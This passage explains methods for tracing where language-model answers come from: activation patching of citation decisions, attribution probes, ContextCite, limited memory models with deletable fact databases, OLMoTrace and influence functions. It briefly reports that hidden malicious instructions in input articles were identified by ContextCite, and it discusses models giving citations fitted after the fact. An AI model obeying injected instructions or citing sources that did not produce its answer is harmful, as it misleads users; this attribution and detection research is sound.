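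A language model computes a vector for every word at each of its layers, or stages of processing. The researchers copied some of these vectors from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching. They measured how much this shifted the model's choice between an opening bracket, which starts a citation, and a period, which ends the sentence without one. On their scale, 0 means the copied vectors had no effect, and 1 means they reproduced the full difference between the two runs.

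One important position was the word "Uganda" in the question. The question is the same in both runs, but the vector for "Uganda" differs because the model has already processed a different document. Copying that vector from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the model marks a name in the question as one that already appeared in the document, and that this mark helps trigger the citation. The vectors at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive, though one would expect them to be if the decision to cite depended on having taken the answer from the document.

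Many other components were involved. Disrupting a single one in the middle layers could remove more than 60% of the citing behaviour, while restoring a single one typically brought back only 10 to 30%. This suggests that several checks must succeed before the model cites. A 20% amplification of the components that favoured citing recovered more than 90% of missing citations and barely affected the answers. Weakening the components that citing relied on removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. These adjustments change how readily the model cites, but they don't necessarily make its citations faithful.

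Matching names is a sensible way to spot a relevant document, so the finding is less damning than it may sound. The comparison sentences were random facts, which would rarely mention Uganda. A sentence such as "Uganda borders Kenya" would be a better test, because it contains the name but not the answer. The study also covers only one model, and the researchers did not trace how that model produces its answers, so the results suggest, but do not show, that answering and citing are separate processes.

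A related approach is to look for signs of whether an answer came from the passage or from the weights. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, needed example answers whose source they knew, so they took Wikipedia passages and tested whether a model could supply a name from each one without seeing the passage. If it could, they deleted the name from the passage, leaving only the weights as a source. Otherwise they left the name in, so the model had to get it from the passage.

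They then trained a linear probe on the model's vectors. The probe multiplies each number in a vector by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into the probability that the answer came from the weights. Across three models, the best probes reached an F1 score of about 0.96. F1 measures classification accuracy, and a perfect score is 1. Classifiers that saw only the text scored about 0.65 to 0.68, so some of the origins could be identified from the wording, but far from all.

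The probes are less reliable in situations that resemble planting. When the correct answer appeared word for word in an unrelated passage, a linear probe's score fell to 0.72, and a more complex probe did little better than chance. Post-rationalization is hardest to detect when the model could have found the answer in either the passage or its weights. The probe traced 87% of such answers to the passage, but that figure can't be checked because nobody knows where the answers really came from.

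If the 87% figure is about right, models usually read the answer from the passage when they can. Citations might then move in a planting experiment even though the answer never came from the weights. One of the three models was Qwen2.5-7B, which is closely related to the one that Khan and Bhuyan tested, but nobody has run both tests on the same answers. The probe also can't identify which of several passages the model used, and each new model needs its own probe.

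### Removing passages at random

*ContextCite* tests how the answer changes when parts of the input are removed, without using the model's own citations. It removes many sentences at once because removing them one at a time would take a run for every sentence, and the Wikipedia articles in one of its test sets had 166 sentences on average and up to 872.

For each run, it keeps or drops every sentence with equal probability. It gives the model what is left and computes the probability $p$ that the model would produce its original answer. The model doesn't write anything new here, because the program only needs the probability of the existing text. After a few dozen runs, the method fits a formula to the results:

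$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}\;\approx\; b+w_1v_1+w_2v_2+\dots+w_dv_d$$

Here $v_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ was in the input and 0 if it was missing, and $w_i$ is its score. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which can take any value and so suits a sum better than a probability between 0 and 1. A score of 3 means that removing the sentence divides the odds of the answer by about 20. If the answer had a probability of 0.90, removing that sentence would lower it to about 0.31.

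With more sentences than runs, many sets of scores would fit equally well. The method therefore uses LASSO, which penalizes large scores and pushes most of them to exactly zero. This works if only a few sentences matter, which the researchers found was usually true. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough to show that two of the input's 98 sentences were mainly responsible for the answer.

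A direct test of such scores is to remove more sentences and check the predictions. The linear datamodeling score compares the predicted ranking of the effects of random removals with the actual ranking. *ContextCite* scored well on this test with two small models and three sets of questions and articles. Even with 32 runs, it matched or beat simpler methods such as measuring how similar each sentence is to the answer. Adding up the model's attention, the numbers that control how much each word draws on the others, worked nearly as well for one model but poorly for the other.

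The method finds text that caused an answer, whether or not that text supports it. When the researchers hid malicious instructions in articles, the instruction got the highest score more than 95% of the time, although some test sets had only about 20 examples. To check for support, the researchers gave a model only the highest-scoring sentences and asked whether its answer followed from them. This identified wrong answers substantially better than giving the model the full text. The check is also close to a test for faithful citations, because a sentence that passes has both influenced the answer and supported it.

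This method requires 32 to 256 extra calls to the model for each answer, while a citation that the model writes itself adds only a few characters. That is reasonable for investigating a suspicious answer, but probably not for every search engine query.

Removal also has trouble with duplicates. If two passages both name Heath Ledger, removing either one alone may change nothing. Random removal sometimes takes out both, so the formula gives each about half the credit. But removing passages doesn't remove what the model learned in training. If the model would have said "Heath Ledger" without any passages, none of them will get a high score, even if the model did take the answer from one of them. Removal can settle whether the model used a passage only if the model can't answer from its weights, and some researchers have tried to train models that way.

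## Limited memory language models: facts moved from the weights to a database

A limited memory language model looks up facts in a database while it writes, and its training is meant to keep it from memorizing them. If that works, deleting a record should show whether an answer depended on it, because the model has no second copy of the fact in its weights. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues introduced these models in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025), and changed "Large" to "Limited" in the title of the final version (2026).

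### Leaving the answer out of the loss

Zhao and colleagues wanted to mark every simple fact in a copy of Wikipedia, about 3 billion words and word pieces long, as an entity, a relation and a value, such as "Poland, capital, Warsaw". GPT-4o did this for a small sample. It had access to each whole passage, so some of its lookups relied on information that only came later in the text. A second model helped filter these out, and a third, trained on the cleaned sample, marked up the rest of Wikipedia. The resulting 54.6 million triples became the database.

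The markup turns "The capital of Poland is Warsaw" into something like this:

> The capital of Poland is [look up: Poland, capital → Warsaw] Warsaw.

"Warsaw" now appears twice, first as the value from the database and then as part of the original sentence. The training loss skips the first one:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\sum_{t} m_t\,\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here $p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$ is the probability that the model assigns to word $x_t$ given everything before it. The switch $m_t$ is 0 for the looked-up value and the marker that closes the lookup, and 1 for everything else. The model is therefore not trained to produce "Warsaw" from memory. It is trained to write the query and to produce the second "Warsaw", which it only has to copy because the word is already in its input.

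When the trained model writes a query, the program turns the query into a vector and fetches the triple whose vector is most similar. If no triple reaches a similarity of 0.6, the program returns the word "unknown". Matching by similarity handles different wordings better than looking up exact addresses, as in Zahn and Chana's store, but it can fetch the wrong record.

### What the models gained

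Zhao and colleagues trained four limited memory models with 124 million to 382 million weights, tiny by current standards, and an ordinary model of each size on the same text. They compared perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. The limited memory models' perplexity was 1.98 points lower (better) on average, and the largest scored 6.3, compared with 7.7 for the ordinary model of the same size. The comparison slightly favors the limited memory models, because the program decided where to do lookups and the model only wrote the queries.

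The gains in factual accuracy were larger. When the 382-million-weight model wrote short biographies, a trusted source supported 31.9% of its statements, compared with 14.0% for the ordinary model. Llama 2, with about 18 times as many weights, reached 34.0%. On questions about obscure subjects, accuracy rose from 22.7% to 50.8%. Scores on general language tests hardly changed.

Deletion also worked in a first test, which used 200 invented authors. Zhao and colleagues deleted the records for 5% of the data, and the model's answers were then statistically indistinguishable from those of a model that had never trained on that 5%. This is close to a leave-one-out experiment without the retraining. Because the authors were invented, though, the model couldn't have learned anything about them elsewhere.

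Real facts are harder to keep out of the weights. With its database switched off, the 382-million-weight model still completed 38.5% of a set of factual statements, compared with 52.0% for the ordinary model. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some knowledge remains in the weights, though some of the statements are also easy to guess. In one, a man is described as "an Indian" and the missing word is "actor". The model gets credit if the right word is among its first five guesses.

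### Co-LMLM: queries that are not text

Many facts, such as why Poland's capital moved from Kraków, don't fit into a triple like "Poland, capital, Warsaw". *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead stores stretches of ordinary text, each tied to the document it came from. When the model produces the marker that opens a lookup, the program searches with the vector the model has computed at that point, so the model no longer has to write a query. Forming a query this way takes about 2.2 milliseconds, compared with 28.6 for a version that writes out a question.

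The model has to learn to produce vectors that find the right text. For each marked fact in the training text, an annotating model wrote a question that the fact answers, such as "What is the capital of Poland?" The model being trained reads both the text and the question, which gives a vector $f_i$ at the lookup and a vector $q_i$ at the end of the question. A second loss then compares them:

$$-\log\frac{\exp(f_i\cdot q_i/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(f_i\cdot q_k/\tau)}$$

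The product $f_i\cdot q_i$ is large when the two vectors point in the same direction. The sum runs over all the questions in the batch, so the loss falls as a lookup moves closer to its own question and away from the others. The constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates them. A symmetric term compares each question with all the lookups in the same way. After training, the program no longer needs the questions. It runs the model over the text once more and stores the vector at each marked fact, along with the fact's words.

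Feldman and colleagues compared this with an ordinary model and with an improved version of Zhao and colleagues' design. All had about 360 million weights and trained on Wikipedia. The figures are percentages:

| Model | Trivia (TriviaQA) | Obscure subjects (PopQA) | Hard short questions (SimpleQA) | Completing statements (T-REx) | Biographies (FactScore) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.5 | 16.2 | 0.3 | 46.3 | 10.0 |
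| Database of triples | 15.6 | 26.6 | 5.6 | 47.4 | 22.9 |
| Co-LMLM | 31.4 | 46.5 | 21.2 | 47.4 | 34.2 |
| Co-LMLM, lookups blocked | 6.0 | 13.5 | 0.7 | 27.4 | 18.7 |

Co-LMLM had a perplexity of 10.5 on articles from Simple English Wikipedia, compared with 14.0 for the ordinary model. A version of Co-LMLM that was also trained on web text scored 21.7% on the hard short questions, about the same as GPT-4o mini and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the larger models, because the test is designed to measure what a model knows without looking anything up.

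The bottom row shows that most of the gain disappears without the database. It also shows that the weights still hold some facts, or at least help the model guess. One way facts get into the weights is through gaps in the markup, because the model trains on an unmarked fact in the usual way. In a check of 25 Wikipedia articles, the annotating models missed 19 of 723 facts.

The most useful result for tracing is an analysis of 100 questions about obscure subjects, 45 of which the web-trained version got wrong. In 32 cases it fetched text that didn't contain the answer, in 12 it never looked up the answer, and in one it fetched the right answer but didn't state it. One of the 32 was a question about who wrote *Rage*. The model fetched "Bob Woodward" and gave that as its answer, but he wrote a different book with the same title. A log of lookups would immediately show where that mistake came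 from.

With triples, the log shows in words what the model looked up, such as the capital of Poland. Co-LMLM's log is less readable because its queries are lists of numbers, though it still shows the retrieved text and its source document. A later model, *Search From the Start* (2026), writes its queries in words again and searches for passages instead of entries on particular entities.

### Deleting a record and asking again

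Raeesi and Roed (2026) tested individual facts in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*. They used Zhao and colleagues' 382-million-weight model and put each question to it in three states:

- **Full:** the record is in the database and lookups work.
- **Deleted, retrieval on:** the record is gone, along with any copies under other names, but lookups still work.
- **Deleted, retrieval off:** the record is gone and the model can't look anything up.

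Let $o$ be the correct answer for fact $f$, and let $Y_{\text{on}}(f)$ and $Y_{\text{off}}(f)$ be the model's answers after deletion with retrieval on and off. The audit computes two quantities, each of which is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't:

$$L(f)=\mathbb{1}\left[Y_{\text{off}}(f)=o\right]\qquad R(f)=\mathbb{1}\left[Y_{\text{on}}(f)=o \text{ and } Y_{\text{off}}(f)\neq o\right]$$

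$L$ counts leakage, meaning correct answers that the model gives from its weights alone. $R$ counts correct answers that the model still gives after deletion only because it can look up other records.

Besides the original database, Raeesi and Roed built twelve small ones about countries, politicians and sports, with 100 to 240 facts each. Some held plain facts and some held facts under alternative names. Others added near misses, which have the same subject but a different answer, or decoys, which lead to the same answer by another route. In all, they tested 2,038 facts in six wordings each, for 12,228 deletions.

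| Database | Correct with the full database | Correct after deletion ($L+R$) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 54.6 million triples | about 46% | 0.7% |
| Plain facts | about 33% | 3.7% |
| Alternative names | about 33% | 6.2% |
| Near misses added | about 46% | 7.2% |
| Decoys added | about 33% | 13.6% |

With retrieval off, the model gave the deleted answer in only 0.11% of the tests, or about 14 times. In the original database, deleting the record removed nearly all the correct answers. This is good evidence that the records caused those answers, and much more direct evidence than a citation, which may have been chosen to fit an answer the model already had.

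The 0.11% probably understates what the weights contain. The same model completed 38.5% of statements without its database, and lucky guesses are unlikely to explain the whole difference. In Raeesi and Roed's example of leakage, the program returns "unknown" when retrieval is off, which may be one reason for the low figure. A model trained to copy whatever the program returns may well copy "unknown" even if its weights favour the right answer. Feldman and colleagues avoided this by preventing their model from starting a lookup.

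This matters a great deal to someone who wants a private fact removed, because a differently worded question might still elicit it. It matters less for tracing, because if the model gives the answer with the record and not without it, the answer depended on the record, whatever else the weights contain.

### How an answer survives

The decoys show how a model can still answer correctly after the record for that answer is deleted. In one example, Raeesi and Roed deleted "United States, capital, Washington, D.C." but left "Government of United States, seat of government, Washington, D.C." in place. The deletion procedure missed the second record because it removes a triple only if the subject, relation and value all match, allowing for alternative names. When the model queried the database for the capital, the program returned the closest remaining record, and the model still answered "Washington,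 D.C." In the database with near misses, the closest record was "United States, largest city, New York City", and the model answered "New York City".

The log is correct in both cases because it names the record that the model received. In the first case, deleting the record didn't change the answer, so someone who looked only at the answers would wrongly conclude that the model hadn't been using that record. Repeated facts cause the same problem when researchers remove documents from training data.

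The share of answers that survived varied widely around the average of 13.6%. With decoys, it was about 35% for countries, 4% for sports and almost zero for politicians. But the politicians' database had produced almost no correct answers to begin with, so almost none could survive, and two of the sports databases had the same problem. The program's settings also made it more likely to return neighbouring records. When no record reached the similarity threshold, it returned the nearest one anyway, whereas Zhao and colleagues' original design returns "unknown".

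Raeesi and Roed also count how often a correct answer appears after deletion even though none of the fetched records was equivalent to the deleted one. This rate is almost identical to $R$, as they prove it must be if the deletion was complete and nothing leaked from the weights. The match therefore confirms that the deletion worked, but it doesn't show that a neighbouring record contained the answer each time. Showing that would require checking the values that the program fetched.

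They suggest deleting similar records along with the target, or storing every alternative wording as a pointer to a single record. The second option would also make tracing easier, since each fact would have only one record. Deleting by similarity seems riskier, because deleting "United States, capital" could also remove "United States, largest city", a similar record that should be kept.

### What the lookups leave out

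Even with the full database, the model was right only about 33% to 46% of the time, so the audit provides little information about most of its answers. Accuracy was low partly because nobody had trained the model to answer questions. It did best when it could continue a sentence, and worst when the prompt included sample questions and answers. A more capable model might use its records more reliably, but it would probably also have more room in its weights for facts that the markup missed. The models in the audit and the original experiments were all too small to settle this.

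The tests also cover only simple facts, and generated text contains more than those. Zhao and colleagues print a biography of Ko Itakura, a Japanese footballer, written by the 382-million-weight model. The model looked up his date of birth and copied it from the record. When it looked up the year he joined his club, it got back the club's name, Kawasaki Frontale, and wrote "2013" anyway. It also wrote, without looking anything up, that he had played baseball when he was young. A reader can trace the date of birth through the log. The year and the baseball claim came from the weights, as did the grammar, the style and the choice of what to look up, so tracing those would require going back to the model's training text.

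## OLMoTrace: searching the training text for matching passages

Anyone who has a model's training text can search it for documents that contain phrases from an answer, even though the model doesn't look anything up in those documents while it writes. In April 2025 the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, released OLMoTrace, which runs this search for Ai2's own OLMo models. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) explain how it works in *OLMoTrace*.

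OLMo 2 32B Instruct, the largest model that OLMoTrace covered at launch, was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). An answer has a few hundred tokens, and any stretch of it might appear somewhere in that text. Scanning all the text for each stretch would take far too long, so OLMoTrace uses an index that the search engine infini-gram builds in advance.

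### Looking up a phrase

The index is a suffix array. To build one, the program takes the text from each word to the end and sorts these endings alphabetically. Suppose the entire training corpus were the sentence "Warsaw is the capital and the largest city". It has eight endings:

| Place in the sorted list | Ending | Starts at word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | and the largest city | 5 |
| 2 | capital and the largest city | 4 |
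| 3 | city | 8 |
| 4 | is the capital and the largest city | 2 |
| 5 | largest city | 7 |
| 6 | the capital and the largest city | 3 |
| 7 | the largest city | 6 |
| 8 | Warsaw is the capital and the largest city | 1 |

The suffix array is just the right-hand column, because the program can read the words from the original text. Sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so both endings that begin with "the" are in places 6 and 7. To find them, the program looks at the middle entry of the list, checks whether "the" belongs before or after it, discards the half that "the" can't be in, and repeats. Doubling the corpus adds only one step, and searching a list of trillions of entries takes about 40 steps.

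The documentation for infini-gram's *Python Package* gives an example from a collection of 394 million tokens. The phrase "natural language processing" fills places 365,362,993 to 365,363,068 in the sorted list, so it occurs 76 times.

OLMoTrace's task is harder because the phrases to look for aren't known in advance. Suppose the model wrote "Warsaw is the largest city in Poland". For each word, the program looks up everything from that word to the end of the answer. Starting at "the", it looks up "the largest city in Poland". The one-sentence corpus doesn't contain this phrase, but the search ends where the phrase would belong, between places 7 and 8. Because the list is in order, one of these two neighbours shares at least as many opening words with the phrase as any other entry. The entry at place 7 shares three words, so the longest match is "the largest city". Each word needs only one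 lookup, and all the lookups can run at the same time.

The longest match starting at "Warsaw" is "Warsaw is the", and the longest starting at "the" is "the largest city". The program drops the matches that start at "is", "largest" and "city" because they lie inside these two, and "in" and "Poland" match nothing. In the real tool, a match must also begin and end with whole words and cannot run past a period or a line break, so a copied paragraph would show up as several matches.

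### From phrases to documents

A long answer can contain far more matches than a user would want to look through. To find the more distinctive ones, OLMoTrace computes

$$P(\text{span})=p(t_1)\,p(t_2)\cdots p(t_n)$$

where $p(t_i)$ is the share of all training tokens that are the token $t_i$. It keeps the spans with the lowest products, which are usually long or contain rare words. Suppose one token in 20 is "the", one in 100 is "is", one in 5,000 is "city", one in 10,000 is "largest" and one in a million is "Warsaw". Then "the largest city" gets one in a billion and "Warsaw is the" gets one in two billion, so the second counts as more distinctive, even though it conveys less.

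The number of spans OLMoTrace keeps is 5% of the number of tokens in the answer, rounded up. It keeps 23 spans for a 458-token answer, the average length in Liu and colleagues' tests, but only one for the short answer about Warsaw. Words without a highlight may therefore still appear in the training text.

OLMoTrace then fetches up to ten documents for each span, choosing ten at random if there are more. It merges overlapping spans into one highlight. If OLMoTrace kept both Warsaw spans in a longer answer, the reader would see "Warsaw is the largest city" highlighted, although the example corpus never contains those five words in a row.

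Finally, the tool ranks the fetched documents with BM25, using the user's question and the model's answer as the query. The user can click on a highlight to see its documents, or on a document to see which parts of the answer it matches. Web pages usually come with their original URL.

### Speed and relevance

Liu and colleagues timed the search on 98 conversations with OLMo models. Finding the spans and fetching the documents took an average of 4.46 seconds per answer. The search ran on one cloud server with 64 virtual processors, 256 GB of memory and 40 TB of solid-state disks, and it needed no graphics processors. Disk reads take up most of the time. Each token in the answer requires about 960 reads, because the index has 12 parts and searching each part takes 40 steps of two reads each.

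The index is large. An infini-gram index of 4.3 trillion tokens takes up 33 TiB, or about 8 bytes per token. Once built, the index can be reused, and each trace takes only a few seconds on one server.

An expert rated the relevance of the top five documents for each conversation from 0 (a different topic) to 3 (exactly the right topic). The first document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. GPT-4o rated the same documents slightly lower but mostly agreed with the expert, so the team used its ratings to improve the settings. For example, keeping the most distinctive spans instead of the longest raised the average for the first document from 1.56 to 1.74.

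With the final settings, GPT-4o rated the first document 1.82 on average and the top five 1.50. It rated 55% of the top five at least 2. These figures may be slightly high because the team had tuned the tool using the same judge's ratings. They also measure only whether a document is about the right subject, and such a document can still contradict the answer.

### What a match means

In one of the paper's examples, a model wrote "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair," and OLMoTrace found those exact words in the training data. It displayed ten documents, the most it fetches for one span, so there may be many more. A user can open one, read the surrounding text and judge whether the website is trustworthy enough to support the statement.

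The match also proves that the words were in the training data, which an ordinary web search can't do, but the model may not have learned the fact from any of these ten pages. Other pages contain the same fact in different words, and the model might have written the same sentence if all ten had been missing.

Another example shows why a matching passage isn't necessarily the cause of a model's answer. While solving a competition problem, an OLMo model calculated that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. The same line of arithmetic appears in the data from post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and solve problems. The model may have memorized that line, or it may have learned the general formula from thousands of other exercises and applied it.

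Liu and colleagues write that the retrieved documents "should not be interpreted as having a causal effect on the LM ...", and that they are not supporting evidence or citations. They chose word matching because they considered that influence functions would take too much computation on trillions of tokens. They assume that documents with matching text are likely to be influential, but they don't test this in the paper. Ai2 (2025) was less careful in its December newsletter, where it described the tool as tracing outputs "back to their source".

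In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, the developer Simon Willison (2025) describes a less useful result from OLMoTrace. He asked a model for a short biography of himself for a conference, and the biography included false statements that he had co-founded the AI company Cohere and worked at Anthropic. None of the training documents that OLMoTrace highlighted had anything to do with him. One was about a different man and matched the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in". The tool had found, at best, the source of a stock phrase, and did not show where the false claims came from.

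The tool misses a reworded passage even when a single document is its source. *The capital of Poland is Warsaw* and *Poland's capital city is Warsaw* state the same fact, but their longest shared phrase is "is Warsaw". *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) measured a similar problem in code, where renaming variables doesn't change how a program works. Each new name interrupts the match, leaving short fragments that many files share.

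The researchers scored OLMoTrace by how high it ranked the true source, with 100% for always ranking it first and 50% for always ranking it second. On renamed snippets of more than 15 tokens, it scored roughly 30 to 45 percentage points lower than another method, HST. It did better than HST on snippets of 7 tokens, which seldom contain a renamed variable. The experiments were preliminary, but renaming variables would hinder any search for exact wording.

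An exact search would also miss documents that make an answer more likely without stating it, such as the passage about a birthplace in Amsterdam that helped a model guess "Dutch".

### NanoKnow: is the answer in the corpus?

An open corpus can also show whether the model had any chance to learn a fact. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) took questions with known answers and searched for those answers in the pretraining text of nanochat, a family of small open models. (Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text.) The corpus contains 97 million educational web documents.

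For each question, BM25 retrieved 100 documents, and a program checked whether any of them contained the correct answer word for word. A language model then judged whether the text around each match answered the question. One question asked who a Justin Bieber song was about, and the expected answer was "Rihanna". A page on Icelandic musicians contained her name but had nothing about the song, so it didn't count.

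Gu and colleagues did this for 3,610 questions that people had typed into Google (Natural Questions) and 10,570 questions about Wikipedia passages (SQuAD). The program found a matching answer for 73.9% of the Google questions, and at least one match passed the second check for 66.2%. For the Wikipedia questions, the figures were 78.9% and 70.9%. So the checking model judged every match to be a coincidence for about one in ten of the questions with a match. OLMoTrace has no such check, although its longer phrases should match by coincidence less often than a single name.

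The researchers then had the models answer the questions without any documents. These are the scores of one model with 1.9 billion weights:

| | Google questions | Wikipedia questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer found in the corpus | 19.6% correct | 11.4% correct |
| Answer not found in the corpus | 0.8% correct | 1.5% correct |

The larger models were also more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers appeared in over 50 documents in the corpus as on those whose answers appeared in only one to five. The smallest models, with 561 million weights, got less than 1% right even when the answer was in the corpus, so they seem to have had too little capacity to memorize it.

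Facts that few websites mention may also be harder to guess, so these results don't prove that the documents caused the correct answers. The Wikipedia questions provide a partial check. When the researchers gave the 1.9-billion-weight model the passage containing the answer, it got 67.2% right if the answer was in its training corpus and 55.4% if it wasn't. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that knowledge in the weights helps even when the passage is available, but the second group of questions could also have been harder. The first group's score was only about 1.2 times the second's with the passage, compared with about 7.6 times without it, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain why the model did so badly on the second group without the passage.

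If a search finds no document that answers a question, the model is very unlikely to answer it correctly from its weights. A researcher learns much less from finding such a document, since the model still failed on at least four out of five of those questions. When the model correctly answered a question that 50 documents answer, NanoKnow can list those documents but can't identify which ones influenced the model's answer.

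### Models with public training data

OLMoTrace originally covered three models: the OLMo 2 models with 32 billion and 13 billion weights, and a smaller model called OLMoE. Ai2 extended it to Olmo 3 in November 2025, and Data Phoenix describes it as part of the Olmo 3.1 release the following month. People can use it through the Ai2 Playground, the institute's chat website. Researchers can also search training data directly through the public service described in infini-gram's *API Endpoint*. As of June 2026, that service had the full training data of the three older models but not of Olmo 3. Ai2 has published the Olmo 3 data too, so others could build an index of it.

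Such openness is rare. Wolfe, in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*, notes that most models advertised as "open" come with their weights but not their data. Ai2's *Olmo 3* names Marin, from Stanford, and Apertus, from Switzerland, as other models with public training data. In November 2026, Ai2 still noted that researchers often get only the final weights.

Publishing a searchable corpus also has risks for the developer. When Liu and colleagues tried to make OLMoTrace display problematic material, they found news articles and song lyrics, but no copyrighted books. They added a filter that blocks documents containing personal information, and a form that copyright holders can use to have a document removed from the search. Both make the trace less complete, because the model's weights still reflect what it learned from the hidden documents.

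A company that keeps its training data private could run the same search internally, since the core of OLMoTrace is open source. The company could then tell a user that an answer matches a particular document, but the user would have no way to check.

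## The influence function: Koh and Liang's method and its assumptions

Influence functions estimate, without retraining, what a model would have answered if a particular document had been left out of its training data. A search of the training text can't show this. Deng and colleagues trace the idea to Hampel's 1974 work in robust statistics, a field that studies how far a few odd observations can distort a result. Statisticians first used such methods on tiny problems, including one from 1980 with 24 observations and 10 parameters. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted the method to modern machine learning, and most later work starts from their formula.

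### Deriving the formula

Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss on example $z$ when the model has weights $\theta$. Training on $n$ examples looks for the weights $\hat\theta$ that minimize the average loss:

$$R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i,\theta)$$

Koh and Liang assume that training finds the minimum of the training loss, that there is only one, and that the loss curves upward from it in every direction.

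Removing an example is an all-or-nothing change, and calculus works with gradual ones. So the derivation gives one example $z$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$ and considers the new minimum:

$$\hat\theta_{\varepsilon}=\arg\min_\theta\; R(\theta)+\varepsilon\,L(z,\theta)$$

Each example already has a weight of $1/n$ in the average. Setting $\varepsilon=-1/n$ therefore cancels $z$ completely and gives the model trained without it.

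At a minimum the slope is zero, so

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\varepsilon)+\varepsilon\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\varepsilon)=0.$$

The next step is to differentiate this equation with respect to $\varepsilon$ and set $\varepsilon$ to zero. The first term changes at a rate of $H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$ at $\hat\theta$. The second term contributes $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$. The two have to cancel, which gives

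$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\varepsilon}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

The gradient measures how strongly the example pulls on each weight, and the inverse Hessian converts that pull into how far the weights move. The same pull moves the weights a long way in directions where the loss curves gently, but barely moves them where it curves steeply, because a small change there would quickly raise the loss on the other examples.

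To find the effect on a query $q$, such as the loss on the answer "Warsaw", one multiplies by the query's own gradient:

$$\mathcal I(z,q)=-\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

In Koh and Liang's convention, this is the rate at which the query's loss changes as $z$ gets more weight. A negative value means that more of $z$ would lower the loss, so $z$ helped. For removal, one multiplies by $-1/n$, and the minus signs cancel:

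$$L(q,\hat\theta_{-z})-L(q,\hat\theta)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Here a positive value means that $z$ helped, as with the leave-one-out effect. Many later papers, including Sindlinger and colleagues' study, use this sign. The two sign conventions are easy to mix up. For example, *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) defines influence as Koh and Liang do, but leaves out the minus sign when it describes removal.

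### An example with three numbers

Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2 and 6. The model has a single weight $\theta$, and its loss on a number $x$ is $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$. The average loss is lowest at the mean, so $\theta=3$.

The slope of the loss on the 6 is $3-6=-3$. Every example's loss has a second derivative of 1, so the average, $H$, is also 1. Multiplying the slope by $1/n=1/3$ gives an estimated change of −1 from removing the 6, so the formula predicts $\theta=2$. Retraining on 1 and 2 gives 1.5.

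Now take a query at 5. Its loss starts at $\tfrac12(3-5)^2=2$, with a slope of −2. The formula predicts that removing the 6 will change the loss by

$$\tfrac13\times(-2)\times1\times(-3)=2.$$

After retraining, the loss is $\tfrac12(1.5-5)^2=6.125$, so the true increase is 4.125. The formula's estimate has the correct sign but is less than half the true increase.

Part of the error comes from the Hessian, which still includes the 6. Removing the 6's share lowers the curvature from 1 to 2/3. Dividing the change of −1 by 2/3 gives −1.5, which is correct, and would raise the predicted increase in the query's loss from 2 to 3. The other 1.125 is missing because the formula treats the query's loss as a straight line, but the slope gets steeper as $\theta$ moves away from 5.

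A Newton step can correct the first error by updating the Hessian as well as the gradient. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, use a version for logistic regression, a simple classifier, in which a denominator makes the same correction as dividing by 2/3. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) finds that when this corrected estimate is accurate, essentially all of the influence function's error comes from leaving the Hessian unchanged.

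Both errors are unusually large here because the 6 is one of only three data points. When the model is the mean of $n$ numbers, the formula gives $(n-1)/n$ of the true change in $\theta$, which is two-thirds for three numbers and 99.9% for a thousand. If these were the only errors, influence functions would work very well on a large training set.

### Koh and Liang's tests

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights, which would be about 146 quadrillion entries for the 382-million-weight limited memory model. Koh and Liang never write the matrix out. A program can multiply the Hessian by a vector in about the time it takes to compute a gradient, and repeating this gives an approximation of $H^{-1}\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)$. The program does this once for each query, then multiplies the result by the gradient of each training example. Later work on language models uses other approximations,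 such as EK-FAC, but still needs a gradient for every example it scores.

Koh and Liang first tested the formula on a model that meets the derivation's assumptions, a logistic regression with 7,840 weights trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. They chose a digit that the model had misread, then retrained the model without each of the 500 most influential training images in turn. The predicted and actual changes in loss on that digit matched closely.

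Koh and Liang also tried the method on a small neural network with 2,616 weights, which doesn't meet the assumptions. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86 for the 100 most influential images. To save time, they removed an image and continued training from the finished weights for 30,000 more steps instead of retraining from scratch, so the test shows only that the formula predicts what happens near those weights.

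A third test used a support vector machine, a classifier whose loss has a sharp corner where the second derivative doesn't exist. The formula greatly overestimated the changes until Koh and Liang rounded off the corner, after which the correlation was 0.95.

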